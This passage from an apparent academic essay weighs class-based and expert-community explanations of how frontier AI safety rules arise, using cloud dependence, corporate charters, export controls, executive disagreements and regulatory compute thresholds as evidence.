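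Rikap's *The Rulers* (2026), which draws on 112 interviews at large companies, extends the argument to the rest of the economy. It describes Disney and Walmart as dependent on the three cloud providers. Jacobin's *The Cloud Cartel Has Created a Global Rentier Economy* (2026) quotes her claim that the three can control "nearly every organization and nation reliant on AI".

The claim about nations is too strong. Washington froze the models of Anthropic, in which Amazon and Google had invested, and the European Commission rejected a management standard whose editor worked for Microsoft. The claim about organisations is better, although depending on Amazon, Google and Microsoft as a group is different from being controlled by any one of them. Common Wealth called OpenAI a Microsoft "satellite", but in November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon. OpenAI could escape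 its dependence on Microsoft only by also renting from other large providers.

Rikap's theory supports the idea that a few companies control the means of producing AI, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single capitalist class. If Walmart pays rent to its cloud provider, the two companies' shareholders have opposed interests in the price. The more cloud companies dominate other businesses, the more reason those businesses' owners have to want stricter rules for cloud companies.

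### Founders, foundations and shareholders

A class consists of people, so control by a few companies isn't quite the same as control by a few owners. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, the founders held 51.5% of the votes at the end of 2023 through a type of share that made up less than 7% of all shares. Nobody has comparable control over Microsoft, where funds that invest other people's savings own much of the stock. A class analyst could reply that fund managers and executives make the decisions there and have similar interests.

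OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to fit into a class analysis. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the board of its business, which became a public-benefit corporation in October 2025. Anthropic is also a public-benefit corporation, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Delaware law requires directors of public-benefit corporations to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. If these arrangements work, the people in charge of two leading developers aren't acting only for the owners of capital.

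The usual reply is that charters stop constraining firms when investors have enough at stake. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to anyone who wanted to leave with him, and he was back as chief executive by 22 November. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it couldn't use that power without risking the company.

But the pressure came from staff as well as Microsoft. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign, and many stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. The episode shows that a non-profit board can't easily defy the people whose money and labour it needs, and that group is wider than the capitalist class.

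The law also gives the public little power to enforce a company's purpose. Only shareholders can sue a Delaware public-benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests it must consider, and they need to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Someone harmed by a model has no right to sue on this ground. Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness because, as the company described it in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

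Charters therefore weaken the link between ownership and control but don't break it. If the trust's directors imposed a pause while the main shareholders openly objected, that would be a good test of how strong the link is.

### The staff letter of July 2026

Employees have also tried to influence the pace of development. In July 2026, staff at AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei published an essay with almost the same title. If the staff changed their employers' minds, labour helped to shape a safety norm, and an explanation based only on owners would be incomplete. If the executives already agreed, the letter is weaker evidence of employee influence. The order of publication doesn't show which happened, because executives may have privately held the same view for months.

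Many of these employees are also part-owners. Suppose an engineer earns $500,000 a year and holds shares worth $5 million. If a slower schedule cuts the company's value by 10%, she loses $500,000, or a year's pay. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright used the term "contradictory" class locations for positions such as manager, and an engineer with this much stock is another plausible example. Her interests as an owner wouldn't explain why she signed a letter that could reduce the value of her shares, but concern about the technology might.

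### Dependence on home states

AI companies sell in many countries and rely on foreign suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. The owners of AI companies therefore benefit from open trade, as the thesis predicts.

The same supply chain gives governments many opportunities to intervene. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier restrictions. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. In August, it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales in return for licences. This suggests that Nvidia's owners do not belong to a class that has captured the American state, since such a class would hardly need to pay for permission to export.

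Governments are also customers and gatekeepers. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Data centres need land, permits and a lot of electricity, and firms cannot quickly move them abroad. Ownership is also more national than the word "transnational" suggests. Carroll cites a finding that American investors owned, on average, 84% of the shares in the 50 largest US-based companies.

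Chinese companies are even closer to their state, although scholars disagree about how to describe the relationship. Carroll accepts the view that China has a "state class" organised around the Communist Party, and notes that most directors of its state-owned companies also hold senior state positions. Robinson (2022) describes private capitalists who depend on the state, and a party elite that depends on both private and state companies. In his account, these companies have invested in one another and are closely tied to foreign capital. This fits Alibaba, a private company with many foreign shareholders, better than it fits a state-owned bank. But both accounts make it doubtful that Chinese owners could join American owners against Beijing's wishes.

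The American companies' campaign to keep working with Huawei in standards bodies is some evidence of an interest that crosses borders. But they mainly wanted to take part in the same meetings as a competitor, and any company might want that without belonging to the same class as its competitor.

Marxists can answer the general point about states with Nicos Poulantzas's argument that the state has "relative autonomy", meaning that it can overrule particular capitalists while protecting capitalism as a whole. In 1977, Fred Block suggested how the state could protect capitalism without a conspiracy. Officials need private investment because it brings jobs, tax revenue and votes, so they avoid policies that would deter investors, even if nobody lobbies them.

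Block's mechanism could help explain why the EU postponed its high-risk duties during a debate about European competitiveness. It explains the H20 case less well, because the US government put strategic aims ahead of substantial revenue. A government that worries about investment mostly worries about investment at home, so the mechanism implies that Washington, Brussels and Beijing will each favour their own companies, which tends to divide a transnational class.

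### The split over American oversight

The owners and heads of AI companies also want different things from governments. According to the anonymous sources behind 李's report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight, but it stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation.

Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises the positions of several technology executives. Zuckerberg thought developers already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace without coordination. Huang dismissed warnings of existential risk as unscientific, though he said a laboratory unable to contain its experiments should shut down. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

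A class analyst can reply that capitalists have always been divided into fractions that earn money differently. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone, so slower development could reduce its sales. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for safety tests, so a rule requiring such tests would hurt them less. In Robinson and Harris's terms, Zuckerberg and Huang look like the free-market faction and Amodei like the regulatory one.

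This description is reasonable, but it doesn't predict very well which side each firm takes. Microsoft rents out computing power and also has much to lose from slower development, yet its chief executive reacted favourably to Hassabis's proposal for a standards body. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, but less than a year later Huang opposed regulation that Anthropic wanted and that mattered a great deal to both companies.

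Both camps then signed the White House accord, which left most decisions with the companies. The administration was not offering anything stronger, so the signatures don't show what each company would have chosen, or whether the camps shared a deeper interest in keeping control of releases.

Companies can also cooperate without their owners acting as a class. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses, with a guarantee that neither will keep the other's data. Each company's own interests are enough to explain this, since each would get a skilled outside tester and an early warning of problems that could damage the whole industry's reputation.

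### Joint action through international institutions

The thesis also implies that the class works through international bodies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei do this in SC 42, but the frontier developers have mostly turned to their own government or to private arrangements.

According to 李, the founders of the planned self-regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, considered several candidates besides the people named earlier. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration; David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist; and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the Commerce Department's AI centre. Former officials, an investor and technical experts would work together on rules for the companies, much as we would expect from Sklair's account of the class.

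But nearly all the candidates made their careers in US government, business or research, and the published list includes no foreign regulator or company. They look more like a national elite than the leaders of a transnational class, though their rules might later spread abroad.

The developers' dealings with foreign public bodies are uneven. According to Fladgate, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". The same month, Anthropic said it would not submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release. This shows that Anthropic did not think it needed the institute's approval, though one decision doesn't amount to a policy.

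There is good evidence that a few companies control the resources and fair evidence that their interests cross borders. There is much less evidence that their owners recognise a common class interest or pursue one through international institutions, which matches Carroll's judgement about capitalists in general.

### Elster's objection

Even if AI owners were a united class, their interests might not explain a particular safety rule. The social theorist Jon Elster made this objection to much Marxist writing in the early 1980s. Marxists often showed that an institution benefited capitalists and treated the benefit as the reason it existed. But an institution's benefits come after it exists, so they can't explain why it was created unless somebody foresaw them and acted.

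Elster accepted two ways of showing that a rule exists because it benefits a group. One is intention, where someone wanted the benefit and had the power to bring the rule about. The other is a feedback loop, where the rule benefits a group and researchers can trace how that benefit, through the group, helps keep the rule in place. Without either, the benefit could be a coincidence.

A start-up that earns $50 million benefits from the $500 million revenue cut-off in California's SB 53, but this alone doesn't show that start-ups wrote the law. Legislators may have wanted to spare small companies the cost, or thought that only large ones could train dangerous models. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would need to know who proposed the cut-off and what reasons they gave.

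The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxist explanations against Elster by arguing that, even before Darwin discovered how natural selection worked, people could reasonably believe that animals had certain features because those features were useful. In the same way, a regular pattern could justify the claim that rules arise because they serve a class, even if nobody yet knows the mechanism. The argument is fair in principle, but it requires many comparable cases, and there are only a handful of important texts on frontier AI safety, several of which borrowed from one another.

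It is easier to meet Elster's demand by finding the mechanism, which may be ordinary. Suppose outside experts propose ten clauses to a committee, five that suit large companies and five that cost them money. The companies draft none of the clauses, but they have enough staff to get three of the costly ones removed. The final text has five clauses that suit the companies and two that don't, so 71% of it is favourable instead of 50%. Selective removal like this would explain why the text favours the companies overall, but not why one surviving clause requires a test every six months rather than every four.

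### Haas's epistemic communities

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Peter Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy goal. Haas argued that officials turn to these experts when they face an uncertain technical problem, and that the experts gain lasting influence if they also obtain posts in government.

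Haas's best-known case was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. He found that countries tended to adopt stronger pollution controls where marine scientists and their allies had gained positions in the administration. Algeria at first suspected that the cleanup plan would hold back its industry, but became more supportive as its own experts gained influence. National economic interests alone would not have predicted this change.

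The researchers who developed tests for dangerous capabilities resemble such a community. They share a method and a policy goal, and they have moved between companies, universities and public bodies. Christiano, for example, also founded the research organisation from which METR grew. The community is fairly narrow, however. AI academics as a whole disagree too much about the risks to count as one.

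Sklair would probably place many of the same people in his class of professionals, so identifying them isn't enough to choose between the theories. Their predictions differ when expert advice would cost the companies money. Haas would expect the advice to succeed if the experts agree and have access to officials, while a class analyst would expect it to fail unless owners can accept the cost.

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, shows how hard it is to test class analysis against Haas's theory. The governor's veto could be a victory for the owners over experts such as Yoshua Bengio, who supported the bill. But the veto is also consistent with Haas's theory, which did not predict success because the experts were divided. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, opposed the bill and later helped lead the expert report that the governor commissioned.

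It might be more useful to follow individual experts who change jobs. If researchers who leave a developer for a public institute keep the same views about thresholds, the developer's interests probably don't explain those views. If many of them become much stricter after leaving, their employment may well have influenced their advice, or at least what they felt able to say in public.

### Participation, missing rules and thresholds

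Class analysis is most useful for explaining who can afford to take part. Standards work takes years of paid time, and research on frontier models needs computing power that few institutions own. Even academics often get it from the companies. In 2018, the last year for which Common Wealth found figures, Amazon made 387 research grants of cloud credit, 81 of them (21%) to the University of California and Harvard. Wealth alone explains much of this, whether or not the owners are united. But class analysis also covers where the wealth comes from, which can't be learned by counting committee members.

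Class analysis can also help explain why nobody proposes certain rules. Common Wealth complains that most policy concerns how people use AI, and leaves aside who builds it and who profits. The main safety texts indeed don't limit a cloud provider's stake in a developer or require public ownership of large computing centres. Companies would have a great deal to lose from either measure, but they would not need to lobby against it if nobody proposed it.

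It is hard to explain why a particular rule was never adopted, because most conceivable rules never are. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson approached this problem by comparing two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a clean-air law in 1949, but Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. The company had done little open lobbying. Crenson argued that its reputation for power had discouraged people from raising the issue, and the comparison with East Chicago made this plausible.

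A similar comparison is possible in AI. The Federal Trade Commission opened a study of partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers in 2024, so a competition agency did take up ownership while safety forums largely ignored it. Company influence in the safety forums could be one reason. Another could be that competition agencies already had a legal mandate to examine ownership, whereas writers of risk-management standards do not. Interviews with civil-society members of the standards committees could help distinguish these explanations, especially if the members had considered proposing rules on ownership and decided there was no point.

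Class analysis explains much less about why officials chose one threshold or test over another. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. Many of the same companies, with the same owners and interests, are subject to both, so those interests alone can't explain the tenfold difference.

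A class analyst might add that American companies have more influence in California than in Brussels, which would explain why California's threshold is higher. It would not explain why the threshold is ten times higher rather than three, or why both thresholds are based on computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is twice the European threshold but a fifth of the Californian one. A 2023 US executive order had also used 10²⁶ for its reporting rule. The European threshold therefore covered at least one leading model of the time, while the American figure was aimed at later ones. To explain the difference, a researcher would need to find out which models the drafters wanted to cover and who advised them on the numbers.
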